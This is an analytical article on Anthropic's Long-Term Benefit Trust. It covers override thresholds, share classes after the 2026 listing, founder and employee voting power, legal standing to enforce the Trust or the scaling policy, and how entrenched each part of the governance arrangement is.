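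Series A, which had a separate vote, raised $124 million from investors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. If investors like these held more than half of the Series A stock and kept it, they could have blocked an override by the group-by-group route, but not one by a coalition with 85% of all the votes.

#### Large investors without votes

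Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so neither would count towards the supermajority. Both companies had put billions of dollars into Anthropic, which raised the worry that they might want it to release models faster. Israel said the Series B stock had no votes either. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had since gone bankrupt, had originally bought much of that stock.

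Other records support this for Google. Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic* describes court filings in which Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no votes, board seat or board observer. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, also examined the partnership, and its *Full text decision* adds that Google's loans to Anthropic could convert only into non-voting shares. Google had a right to be consulted on significant business issues, and it supplied Anthropic with computing capacity. It could therefore press its views on the company's leaders, but it could not vote to remove the Trust's powers.

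Leaving these shares out gave the remaining ones more weight. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports the stakes that Anthropic expected the two companies to have after its listing, about 28.4% together. If they held roughly that much beforehand, at most 71.6% of the stock carried votes. On a simple assumption of one vote per share:

- 85% of the votes came to about 61% of the company (0.85 × 71.6).
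- 15% of the votes came to about 11% of the company (0.15 × 71.6).

The real figures were probably a bit lower, because other investors also held non-voting stock. An 85% threshold is still high, but owners of less than 85% of Anthropic could meet it.

Nobody outside the company seems to have worked out who held the rest of the votes. Stein-Perlman tried and concluded that public information was not enough, partly because some Series C shares carried voting rights and others didn't.

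A blocking share could also shrink. Someone with 16 votes out of 100 could stop the 85% route, but if the company issued ten new voting shares to somebody else, those 16 votes would be only 14.5% of the total, too few to block it. loops found that under the charter of September 2026 a simple majority of the board could issue additional authorized stock, with some protections against dilution for certain kinds of issue. To defeat such a plan, the Trust's directors would have needed at least half the board and no tie-breaking vote against them.

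### The argument that the Trust might be powerless

Stein-Perlman wrote the best-known criticism of the Trust, a May 2024 post on AI Lab Watch, before seeing the charter. The first of its three main objections was that Anthropic had not published the terms of the override, so outsiders could not tell how hard it was to use. The second was that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to use it easily. The third was that stockholders might never have to use it, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid doing anything stockholders disliked.

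Stein-Perlman also inferred that Anthropic most likely withheld the percentage because it looked bad, since the company could easily have given the number instead of writing "supermajority". One reader suggested instead that the Trust might be strong and that Anthropic might not want investors to worry about a repeat of OpenAI's boardroom crisis. Another replied that major investors would surely know the terms already. That seems right, although customers and smaller investors might still have worried.

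Several readers thought that "powerless" went too far. One would have used the word only if investors could trivially stop the Trust from doing its main job, for example with a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. The charter's terms fell between this view and Stein-Perlman's. Simple majorities were in fact enough until November 2025, but they had to come from three separate groups, one of them the founders, and amending the charter also required the approval of 75% of the directors.

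Anthropic said little in reply. An employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, told Stein-Perlman that the company would probably publish more about its governance. Israel's comments to TIME addressed the point about Amazon and Google much more directly and greatly weaken it.

After studying the investments further, Stein-Perlman tentatively decided the thresholds were "super reasonable", but still objected to the hidden terms. Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and promise to announce major changes to the Trust promptly. If Anthropic would not publish the agreement, it could let a trusted outsider read it in confidence and report any serious concerns.

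The implicit threat of an override is harder to assess, because it could work without leaving any evidence. The thresholds made it fairly weak if it came from outside investors alone, but it was more serious if it came from the founders. A proposal to weaken the scaling policy has to come from the chief executive, who is a founder, so trustees who opposed one would have been opposing someone whose votes counted heavily in any override. The chief executive would still have had to persuade most of the other founders and many of the investors. An override over safety would also have embarrassed a company that advertised the Trust as a safeguard, if the public had heard about it.

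### The charter of September 2026

Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026. loops read the new version in early October and found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. The closest provision was a procedure for converting the Class T stock into ordinary common stock, which would end the Trust's power to elect directors. Conversion required a supermajority of several classes of stock and the Trust's consent. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

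This reading is probably compatible with what Stein-Perlman found in 2024, although the two appear to conflict and Anthropic may have removed something in between. The 2024 charter already had the conversion procedure, which Stein-Perlman also understood to require the Trust's decision. The charter's voting thresholds set conditions for changing the Trust's rights but did not clearly let stockholders change those rights against the trustees' wishes. Stein-Perlman also noticed a clause that seemed to stop Anthropic from disempowering the Trust while the Class T stock existed. That clause was hard to reconcile with the one on amendments, and Stein-Perlman set the problem aside as a likely misunderstanding.

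If the override was in the trust agreement all along, its stockholder thresholds were probably the same as the charter's, or very similar, because Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts used "a single, harmonized set of processes". It is much less clear that the trust agreement also required the approval of 75% of the directors, because the designers' description of the override mentions only stockholders.

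By June 2026, Fortune had covered a Harvard Law paper that described Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could use the override to terminate the Trust, not just amend it (Fortune, 2026). This may make little practical difference, since stockholders who could rewrite every important term of the Trust would hardly need to abolish it. The November listing then changed who held the relevant votes.

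### Whether the Trust's majority could change without its approval

In a 2025 forum discussion, an Anthropic employee defended the Trust by pointing out that it could use its stock to appoint a majority of the board, and wrote that this "cannot change without the approval of the LTBT". In a footnote, the employee made an exception for amendments to the Trust arrangements, but considered such amendments extremely difficult to make.

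Without the footnote, the claim contradicts the designers' account of the override. The charter gives the claim some support, because converting the Class T stock needed the Trust's agreement. But "the Trust" and "the present trustees" are not the same thing, and the override could have exploited the difference. Stockholders might have gone about it like this:

1. Reach the required supermajority and amend the trust agreement so that they can replace the trustees.
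2. Appoint new trustees, who now control the Class T stock.
3. Have the new trustees agree to convert the stock, or keep it and use it to elect different directors.

The Trust would have approved the loss of its majority, but only after the stockholders had replaced its trustees. The rule requiring approval from 75% of the directors might not have prevented this either, because the new trustees could have removed the directors their predecessors chose and appointed others who would vote for a charter amendment.

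This sequence assumes that the trust agreement let stockholders change how trustees are chosen and that no other clause prevented it. The designers' phrase about amendments that "could materially alter the Trust or its rights" seems broad enough to include such a change, but only the text of the agreement could confirm this.

With the footnote, the employee's claim is roughly right. From November 2025, an override needed either 85% of the votes or large shares of three groups with different interests. The old trustees had no vote to cast against it, but they would probably have had some warning while the stockholders gathered support, and could have made the dispute public.

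## Who can change or end the Trust since the 2026 listing

The co-founders' single Class F share now carries 50.1% of any general vote of Anthropic's stockholders, so everyone else combined cannot outvote them, as Wise (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The co-founders could therefore almost certainly block an override of the Trust, but probably could not carry one out alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that they would need the employees, who have a new kind of stock for a few special votes. Amazon and Google have no say, and public investors have at most a supporting role.

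The trust agreement is no longer secret. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it as Exhibit 99.1 of the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed on October 26. Exhibit 99.2 is a founder agreement. Before the filing, loops had guessed that the listing might make the trust agreement public.

Neither Mowshowitz's list of main points nor the Reuters story on KSL gives the size of the vote needed for an override. But the descriptions of each class of stock narrow down who could vote, and we can work out what the likely thresholds would require with simple arithmetic.

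### Changing the charter or the trust agreement

The charter gives the Class T share its votes, and the trust agreement determines who casts them. Someone who wanted to disempower the trustees could try to change either document.

The charter is the harder of the two to change. Delaware law requires the board to propose an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the Trust elects four of the seven directors. The law also gives holders of a class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would weaken that stock's powers. The Trust owns the only Class T share, so the trustees alone cast that vote. If they voted no, the founders and employees could not use an ordinary amendment to take away the Trust's board seats.

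That separate vote covers only amendments. A charter can provide in advance that a class of stock loses its powers after some event, such as a stockholder vote of a certain size, without any amendment. KSL reports that Anthropic's filing addresses the possibility that the Class T stock ceases to exist or passes to someone not bound by the company's mission. Anthropic's stated aim was to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that the stock has no expiration date, so it would presumably disappear only if somebody chose to end it.

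If an outsider did get the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Those provisions would do little to protect the scaling policy, because directors can satisfy them in many ways, and a new holder could choose directors who preferred the weaker ones.

A merger might also get around the separate vote. Delaware law does not automatically give every class of stock its own vote on a merger, so a merger can eliminate a class unless the charter prevents it. The board must also approve a merger, so on a full board at least one of the Trust's directors would have to support it. Anthropic's lawyers surely know of this problem and may have written in a specific protection.

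Amending the trust agreement would not change the Class T share or its votes, but it could give new trustees control of the share. According to loops, any override was in the trust agreement, but Anthropic has since replaced the charter, so the override could now be in either document or split between them.

### How the founders decide the Class F vote

A company called the Founder LLC holds the Class F share. Popular AI names its first members:

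- Dario Amodei
- Daniela Amodei
- Tom Brown
- Jack Clark
- Jared Kaplan
- Sam McCandlish
- Christopher Olah

Ben Mann is not on the list and has no say in how the share is voted. When Dina (2026) reported his absence in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, the company replied that it was still fair to call him a co-founder.

The LLC casts the whole 50.1% the way a majority of the continuing founders decides, so four founders can commit the votes of all seven. New stock does not dilute this share, no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic sells.

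The founders also own ordinary Class A stock, which raises their share of the general vote from 50.1% to roughly 57%. They hold about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg, or 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into the charitable Public Benefit Fund, which implies roughly 17 billion shares overall. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of those as Class N stock, which leaves between 11 and 12 billion Class A shares. The founders own around a seventh of these, which adds about 7 points to their 50.1%.

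#### When the founders disagree

If Anthropic's stockholders voted on overriding the Trust, with four founders in favour and three against, the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote would go in favour. The three dissenters could still vote their own Class A stock against, but that stock carries only about 3% of the general vote.

Under the thresholds Stein-Perlman found in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, one of the two routes to an override previously required 75% of the founders' voting stock. Three dissenting founders out of seven, with average holdings, could have blocked that route, but they would now have to persuade a fourth.

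If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. With seven founders and a yes-or-no question, this can happen only if someone abstains, but it becomes much more likely once one founder has left. Suppose the remaining six divide evenly and Class A holders vote 60% in favour and 40% against. The Class F share then adds about 30 points in favour and 20 against, so the overall result is also 60 to 40, and the Class A holders decide that vote.

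#### When the share ends

The founders can keep the Class F share while owning very little of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in the controlling vote. If all seven did that, they would together own about 0.2% of the company.

The share ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days, so five would have to leave. Until then, each departure gives the remaining founders more power. With three left, any two can direct 50.1% of the general vote, and those two could be the Amodei siblings, the company's chief executive and president.

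### What employees vote on

The employees can vote their Class E stock only on "certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to let the employees cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

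Rijo adds that employees lose the stock if they go to work for a competitor. This is a sensible way to keep people at rival companies from voting on how Anthropic governs itself. But an employee who resigned over a weaker scaling policy and joined another AI company would also have no vote if that policy led to a dispute with the Trust a few months later.

Between October and November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it planned to authorize the Class E stock immediately before completing the offering, instead of upon completion. The founders were also due to receive their share immediately before completion, so the change removed a brief period in which the founders' votes would have existed but the employees' would not.

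#### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

Mowshowitz gives this reading of the founders' power in one line of a summary: "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust.

Stockholders do not vote on the scaling policy, so the founders and employees could not use their votes to adopt a weaker version that the Trust's four directors had rejected. They would have to change or end the Trust's powers, get different directors onto the board, and have the new board approve the weaker version.

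The claim is probably right if read that way. It fits the description of Class E votes as protections, because a rule on who can alter the Trust is an obvious thing to protect. It also fits the plan for tie-breaking votes. If the founders wanted to override the trustees and the trustees refused, somebody would have to settle the matter, and the employees are a plausible choice. It would also be odd for Mowshowitz to mention the employees if the founders could act alone.

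The line doesn't specify whether agreement from the founders and employees is enough, or whether some Class A holders must agree too. The table shows how much depends on this.

| If an override needs | Who could carry it out | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the founders and, separately, by the employees | The founders and employees | Either group |
| A supermajority of the general vote | The founders and enough Class A holders | The founders, or enough Class A holders |
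| Both | All three groups together | Any one of the three |

Mowshowitz's wording best fits the first row, where public investors could neither start an override nor prevent one. The trustees' safety would then depend heavily on how freely the employees could vote. Anthropic's executives hire, promote and can dismiss the employees, and two of the executives are also founders with a say over the Class F share, so a secret ballot would help a great deal.

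### Why Amazon and Google have no general vote

Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which gives its holders a vote only where the law requires one. Zinner puts their stakes after the offering at 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, before the underwriters bought extra shares, which diluted both slightly.

At the time of the listing, Anthropic privately sold another $26 billion of this nonvoting stock to Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Five of the seven already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Because the stock carries no votes, Anthropic can take a supplier's money without giving the supplier a say in who runs the company. The lack of votes presumably also makes the investments easier to defend to competition regulators, particularly Google's, since Google builds rival models.

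The exception for votes required by law is narrow. Delaware law gives holders of non-voting stock a vote on charter amendments that would worsen their own stock's rights. If Anthropic proposed to cut the economic rights of Class N stock, Amazon and Google could vote. Ending the Trust would not trigger the exception because it would leave those rights unchanged.

Class N stock can generally become voting stock only after its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake this way, the buyers would get about 2.5 billion voting Class A shares. Other Class A holders would each have a smaller part of the 49.9%, and the founders' Class A holding would fall from about a seventh of the class to about an eighth. The Class F share would stay at 50.1%. Amazon could therefore bring new voters into a dispute over the Trust only by selling its stake.

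These investors do have other kinds of leverage. Zinner describes contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on suppliers' financing, which delivery milestones release money, and what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic may be more responsive to investors whose next payment it needs. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure, and none of them would count as votes in an override.

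### The founders' arithmetic

Suppose that Anthropic counts an override on the general vote and requires T percent of it. The founders start with 50.1, and all Class A stock together has 49.9. They therefore need this share of the Class A votes:

(T − 50.1) / 49.9

They are about 16.6 points short of a two-thirds threshold and need a third of the Class A votes to reach it. At 75% they are 24.9 points short and need half. The last column of the table assumes that the founders hold a seventh of the Class A stock and vote it in favour.

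| Threshold | Share of all Class A votes needed | Share needed from Class A holders other than the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% | 22% |
| 75% | 50% | 42% |
| 80% | 60% | 53% |
| 85% | 70% | 65% |

With a two-thirds threshold, the founders would need fewer than one in four of the other Class A votes, which a few large, friendly investors might be able to supply. They would need only about two in five at 75%, and nearly two in three at 85%, the highest figure in the older charter.

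Low turnout could make an override harder, but only if the current rule counts all outstanding voting shares, as the older charter did. In that case, if 30% of Class A stock doesn't vote, the founders would need about 71% of the Class A votes cast to reach a 75% threshold, and practically all of them to reach 85%.

People who bought shares in the offering could do little to change the result. Anthropic sold 1,127,000,000 Class A shares at $83 each, including the underwriters' extra shares. These make up about a tenth of all Class A stock and carry about 5% of the general vote. Earlier investors, employees and the founders presumably own most of the rest.

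The founders' share of the class should shrink as they give their stock away. If they gave away 80% of it along with the votes, they would have about 3% of the Class A votes, and at a two-thirds threshold they would need 31% from everybody else instead of 22%. But a donor can keep the votes. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies in the filing, which are permanent authorizations that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. If other founders made similar arrangements, they would lose hardly any influence over the Trust by donating their shares.

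If the founders were deadlocked, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes, so supporters of an override would need T percent of the Class A votes. At a two-thirds threshold, the required share would rise from 33% to 67%. A founder who wanted to protect the Trust but couldn't win over a majority of the founders could therefore make an override much harder by producing a tie.

### After the Class F share ends

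Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That is plausible for control of the board, because the trustees would still elect four of the seven directors and no single group would have a built-in majority of the general vote for the other three.

The trustees might become easier to override. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports a Harvard Law paper's warning that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. Investors cannot do this in a general vote as long as a majority of the founders votes the Class F share against them. Once that share is gone, Class A holders will have the entire general vote. If an override then needs 75% of that vote, a large enough coalition of investment funds could reach the threshold without any founder's support.

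If an override also needs the employees' approval, and that requirement remains after the Class F share is gone, the employees' vote may matter more then than it does now. The vote and the size of the required majority would be the only remaining checks on an override by investors.

KSL reports that the board will divide at the same point into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors from a board like this only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. The trustees would keep their current freedom to dismiss Class T directors only if Anthropic's charter makes that exception. Without it, they might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who had voted to weaken the scaling policy.

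### Before and after the listing

An override used to require agreement among people with quite different interests, including founders and outside investors. If Mowshowitz is right, it now requires agreement between two groups who work at the same company, one of which manages the other.

The earlier column of the table uses the thresholds that applied from November 2025.

| Group | Before the listing | Since the listing |
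|---|---|---|
| Co-founders | Could block one route with more than 25% of the founders' voting stock | Cast 50.1% of the general vote as a block; almost certainly have to agree |
| Outside investors with votes | At least some had to agree on either route | Share the other 49.9% with all Class A holders; cannot act without the founders |
| Employees | Voted only through any voting stock they owned | Also have Class E votes; probably have to agree |
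| Amazon and Google | No vote | No vote |
| Trustees | Could refuse an ordinary charter change, but had no vote on an override | Can refuse an ordinary charter change; probably still have no vote on an override |
| Directors | 75% had to approve a change to the Trust's rights in the charter | Have to propose any charter amendment, by at least an ordinary board vote |

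## Who can go to court if the Trust or the policy is bypassed

Rules about votes and consultation protect the scaling policy only if someone can get a court to enforce them. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who gets to say no when the company's commercial interests conflict with its mission. A judge could, but only in a case brought by someone with standing, the legal right to sue over a particular matter. For most of Anthropic's arrangement, only the company and its stockholders have standing.

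### Who enforces the trust agreement

The Trust is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue neglectful trustees. Delaware's law on purpose trusts (title 12, section 3556 of its code) lets the terms of the trust appoint an "enforcer" to fill this role. If the terms name nobody, or the last enforcer is no longer willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's trust and corporate disputes, can appoint one.

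According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a sufficient percentage of its equity for a sufficient time. Their 2023 account doesn't specify the percentage or the time. People who bought shares in November 2026 presumably have to wait, while the founders and early investors have held theirs for years. Amazon and Google have no vote on an override, but they own a lot of equity, so they might qualify unless the agreement counts only voting stock.

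Under section 3556, a member of the public cannot ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer without an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest", and the trust's terms can take away even that right. An earlier text from the Delaware General Assembly applied the same test to trusts for the care of animals, where the person looking after the animal would probably pass. It is much harder to think of anyone with a special interest in the long-term benefit of humanity. A court would probably find that a charity working on AI risk has only a general public interest.

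#### The worry about who the enforcers are

The company and its stockholders are the ones who can enforce the Trust, which exists partly to restrain them. Stein-Perlman worried in 2024 that this was a loophole. An independent person replied that it was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. Stein-Perlman welcomed the reply but had not verified it and remained somewhat suspicious.

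The reply seems right about the law, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because the trustees' main duty, to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission, is so broad. If they replaced two directors to stop a change to the scaling policy and the company lost a year's lead as a result, a group of large stockholders could claim that the trustees had neglected profit. The trustees would probably win if they had thought the matter through, but even a weak lawsuit can intimidate people who serve as trustees alongside another career.

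Two things make such a suit less likely. First, under the current section 3556, an enforcer is a fiduciary by default, so stockholders who sued just to raise the share price would risk breaching their duty, but the trust agreement can waive that default. Northern Trust, a bank that publishes a guide to Delaware trust law, notes that the state modified the section in 2025. This provision may be one of the additions. Second, the board ultimately decides whether the company sues, and the trustees elect most of the board.

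The bigger problem for the scaling policy is that the trustees might do too little. If they ignored a dangerous change, the company could sue them for neglect, but its board would have just approved the change. Large stockholders could also sue, but they might expect to profit from the change. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily, since section 3556 lets the trust agreement appoint anyone as an enforcer. For example, the agreement could give a retired judge or a safety research institute the right to sue trustees who stopped doing their job.

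### What the trustees can sue over

The trustees can go to court to protect the Trust's own rights. If Anthropic refused to seat a director they had elected, they could use the Court of Chancery's fast procedure for disputes over who is validly on a board. They could also sue if the company broke its contract to give them information or skipped an advance notice that the charter requires.

The duty to consult the trustees about the scaling policy is harder to enforce, because it comes from the policy itself. A court can undo a board decision that violates the charter or the bylaws, but the policy is part of neither, and it is not clearly a contract with the trustees either. The trustees would have a much better case if the trust agreement or one of their contracts with the company repeated the duty. The same is true of their veto over Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk.

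They would also need money for lawyers, and Anthropic might well refuse to fund a lawsuit against itself on the grounds that it is a clearly unreasonable expense. A prepaid legal budget that the company could not withdraw during a dispute would help.

### Suing the directors for failing to balance

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires Anthropic's directors to balance profit against the public's interests, independently of the Trust. In principle, someone could argue that a reckless change to the scaling policy violates this duty.

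Section 365 makes that argument very hard to win. The directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the company affects or to those its public benefit is meant to help. The law also treats a director's balancing decision as satisfying their duties to the company and its stockholders if it meets these conditions:

- The decision was informed.
- The director was disinterested, meaning free of a personal conflict.
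- It was not such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Owning Anthropic stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to meet the balancing requirement has not acted in bad faith or disloyally under the two rules that let a company shield its directors from damages and cover their legal costs. Rijo lists indemnification, the promise to cover such costs, among the subjects of the contracts Anthropic filed. A successful plaintiff might therefore get an order blocking or reversing a decision, but probably little money from the directors.

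#### The minimum stake

Under Section 367, the plaintiffs in these suits must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they must own either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the offering, a 2% stake in Anthropic would be worth $30 billion. Even a co-founder with 240 million shares owns only about 1.4% of the company. By contrast, a $2 million stake at the offering price of $83 takes 24,097 shares. The listing therefore allowed many more people to go to court, quite possibly including some of Anthropic's own safety researchers.

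The section's threshold is based on shares, not votes, so holders of the nonvoting Class N stock can qualify. Anthropic created the Trust to guard the balance between profit and mission, but the Trust almost certainly can't sue over that balance alone, because it owns one share out of roughly 17 billion and its trustees may not own any others. It could presumably join a suit with other stockholders who hold enough. A hedge fund with $2 million of stock can sue by itself, and it may well want to argue that Anthropic is spending too much on safety.

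In a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, the plaintiff must generally also have owned stock at the time of the decision. Someone who first bought shares in November 2026 could not bring such a suit over version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February. An early employee who already owned stock in February might be able to, because section 367 measures the size of the stake on the day of the suit.

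The plaintiff in a derivative suit must also ask the board to act first, or show that at least half the directors (four of seven) could not consider the request impartially. The directors the Trust elects are mostly wealthy outsiders with no job at Anthropic, so a court would probably find them impartial. Their independence helps the company's governance but makes it harder for a stockholder to get past this stage.

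### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives a public official a role. Since January 2026, it has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not need anyone's permission for the change, and the law does not forbid weakening the framework.

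Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations, and the penalty for each is at most $1 million. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The publicity and the investigation would probably worry the company more than the fine.

SB 53 also applies only indirectly to the scaling policy, which is voluntary. Anthropic complies with the law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. If the board weakened only the scaling policy, the law would not require Anthropic to justify the change. If the change also affected the compliance framework, for example by lowering the same security standard in both, the company would have to explain it publicly. That would go further than the scaling policy's own rules, which require Anthropic to log what changed.

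The law also bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic broke the scaling policy while telling the public that it was complying, the attorney general might be able to sue over that statement.

### Three ways to bypass the Trust or the policy

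The table gives the most promising claim for each of three events, assuming that no contract or charter provision repeats the policy's promises to the trustees.

| Event | Who might sue | Ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board changes the policy without consulting the Trust | Stockholders with $2 million of stock | The decision was not properly informed | The board can consult the trustees and vote again |
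| The board consults the Trust and then weakens the policy | The same stockholders | The directors failed to balance the required interests | The legal protection for their decisions |
| The company breaks the policy without changing it | California's attorney general, or investors | The company misled people about its conduct | Someone has to find out, and the statement has to be specific |

#### No consultation

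If the board changed the policy without consulting the trustees, the trustees would be the obvious people to complain, but they might have no legal claim. The directors could also argue that by adopting the new policy they had replaced the old one, including its consultation procedure.

A stockholder could argue, less directly, that the directors don't qualify for the protection of Section 365, which covers only informed decisions. If the board ignored the one outside body that the company's own rules required it to hear, that is decent evidence that the directors were not informed. The argument still applies, but more weakly, if the trustees received a forty-page draft the day before the vote. Even if the directors lost that protection, the stockholder would still have to show that they had failed to balance the interests.

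Even a complete victory in court might not achieve much, because the board could respond to a suspension of the change by consulting properly and adopting the same text. The delay might still be useful if the trustees used it to find new directors. A minimum notice period in the company's contract with the Trust would let the trustees ask a court for that delay themselves.

#### Consultation, then a weaker policy

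Once the board has consulted the trustees, a challenger can no longer argue that it skipped the consultation. The directors can also cite the consultation as proof that they were informed, even if every trustee objected.

The remaining claim is that no sensible person would have approved the change, which would be difficult to prove. Even Version 3.0's removal of the promise to pause won over outside critics such as Williams and Freund, so a court would hardly conclude that no sensible person could approve it. A plaintiff might do better against a more extreme change, such as abolishing all testing for biological weapons risks the week before releasing a much more capable model.

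In nearly every realistic case, then, the trustees would have to rely on their power to choose and remove directors.

#### A broken policy

If Anthropic released a significantly more capable model and never published the risk analysis that its policy requires, it would breach the policy, but that is not in itself illegal because the policy is voluntary. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the compliance framework contained the same promise.

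Stockholders could claim that the directors had failed to oversee the company. Delaware courts allow such claims when directors knowingly ignore serious warning signs, but plaintiffs rarely win them. The claims are strongest when the company has broken the law. The quarterly updates on suspected breaches would make it difficult for directors to say they didn't know. Stockholders, including the Trust, which owns a share, can ask to inspect board minutes if they have a proper purpose.

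Investors might also sue under federal securities law if they lost money because Anthropic had misled them about following its policy. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected such a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated its code of ethics, because the code expressed aspirations and did not promise that everyone would comply. Much of the scaling policy is more specific than a code of ethics. For example, a court can check whether Anthropic kept a promise to publish a report within 30 days. But whenever the board replaces "will" with "aims to", it weakens both the policy and the investors' legal claim.

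Employees are the most likely to discover a breach. SB 53 protects those who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and lets them sue if the company retaliates. But the lawsuit would be about the retaliation, and they could not use it to make the company follow the policy.

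## How hard the check is to remove

A court will rarely protect the scaling policy, so whether the policy lasts depends mostly on how hard each part of the arrangement is to change. Lawyers call a rule or body entrenched if changing it takes more than an ordinary decision. For example, Congress can pass a law by simple majorities, but an amendment to the US Constitution must be ratified by three-quarters of the states.

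Entrenchment at Anthropic could protect the policy, the Trust or the people in charge, and protecting one doesn't protect the others. For example, the Trust could survive for decades with different trustees and a much weaker policy, or the founders could stay in control while the policy changed every month.

| What someone might want to change | Who has to agree | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the scaling policy | A majority of the board, after consulting the trustees | Low |
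| An individual trustee | The other trustees, who reconsider each member every year | Low for the trustees, high for anyone else |
| The trust agreement, without the trustees' consent | Probably the founders and the employees | Fairly high |
| The Trust's seats in the charter, by ordinary amendment | The board, the stockholders and the trustees | High |
| The founders' Class F share | The founders, among others | Very high |

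Of these, the founders' control is the hardest to undo and the policy is the easiest, which is an odd order if the aim is to hold the company to its safety rules.

### Deleting the duty to consult

The duty to consult the Trust is in the scaling policy itself, so the board can delete it the same way it changes any other part of the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose a version without the clause, the board would consult the trustees, and a majority of the board would approve it. After that, the policy would not require the board to consult anyone. The board could also delete the clause and weaken the rest of the policy in a single vote.

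The clause therefore guarantees only that the trustees will be consulted before Anthropic removes it. Some constitutions avoid this problem by making the amendment rule at least as hard to change as the rules it protects. Anthropic could do the same by moving the duty to consult into its charter or its contract with the Trust.

Entrenching the whole policy would make it harder to improve. Anthropic came to think that some of the tests in version 1.0 were poor, and version 3.2 gave the trustees new powers. A policy that was very hard to amend would have preserved those tests and might have blocked the new powers. Entrenching only the procedure would let the company improve its rules while ensuring that someone outside management saw each change in time.

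### A policy protected in layers

The wording of the policy is only the first of three layers that someone could change:

1. The board can change the policy.
2. The Trust elects most of the board.
3. Others can change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

Someone who wants a weaker policy needs to change only one of these layers, and can choose the easiest. If management can persuade a single Class T director, it doesn't need the votes to override the Trust.

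A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose the three other directors support a change, and management has a 20% chance of persuading each of the four Class T directors, independently of the rest. Management then has a 59% chance of persuading at least one (1 − 0.8⁴). If it persuades none, it has a 5% chance of getting its way through an override, for a total of 61%. Cutting the override's chance of success to 1% lowers the total only to 59%. Keeping it at 5% but halving the chance of persuading each director lowers the total to 38%.

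Real directors talk to each other, so their votes aren't independent. Management may also persuade them because it is right. Still, the choice of directors probably affects the policy more than the exact override threshold does.

The harder layers matter when all four Class T directors refuse and management looks for a way around them, such as adding seats to the board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a 2026 paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, describes a rule in Anthropic's charter of early 2026 that blocked this route. Nobody could change the number of directors without the Trust's consent, unless the Trust elected at least half of any new ones. If the board had added two seats, the Trust would have kept its majority, with five of nine. Anthropic has replaced that charter, but it had little reason to drop the rule.

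### The case for an override

Fried and Reiter call people like the trustees "self-appointed mission guardians", who can override investors' wishes and decide how much profit a company should give up for its mission. They are "agents without principals" because they act on behalf of humanity, which can't dismiss them. The trustees choose their own successors and neither gain nor lose money if they decide badly.

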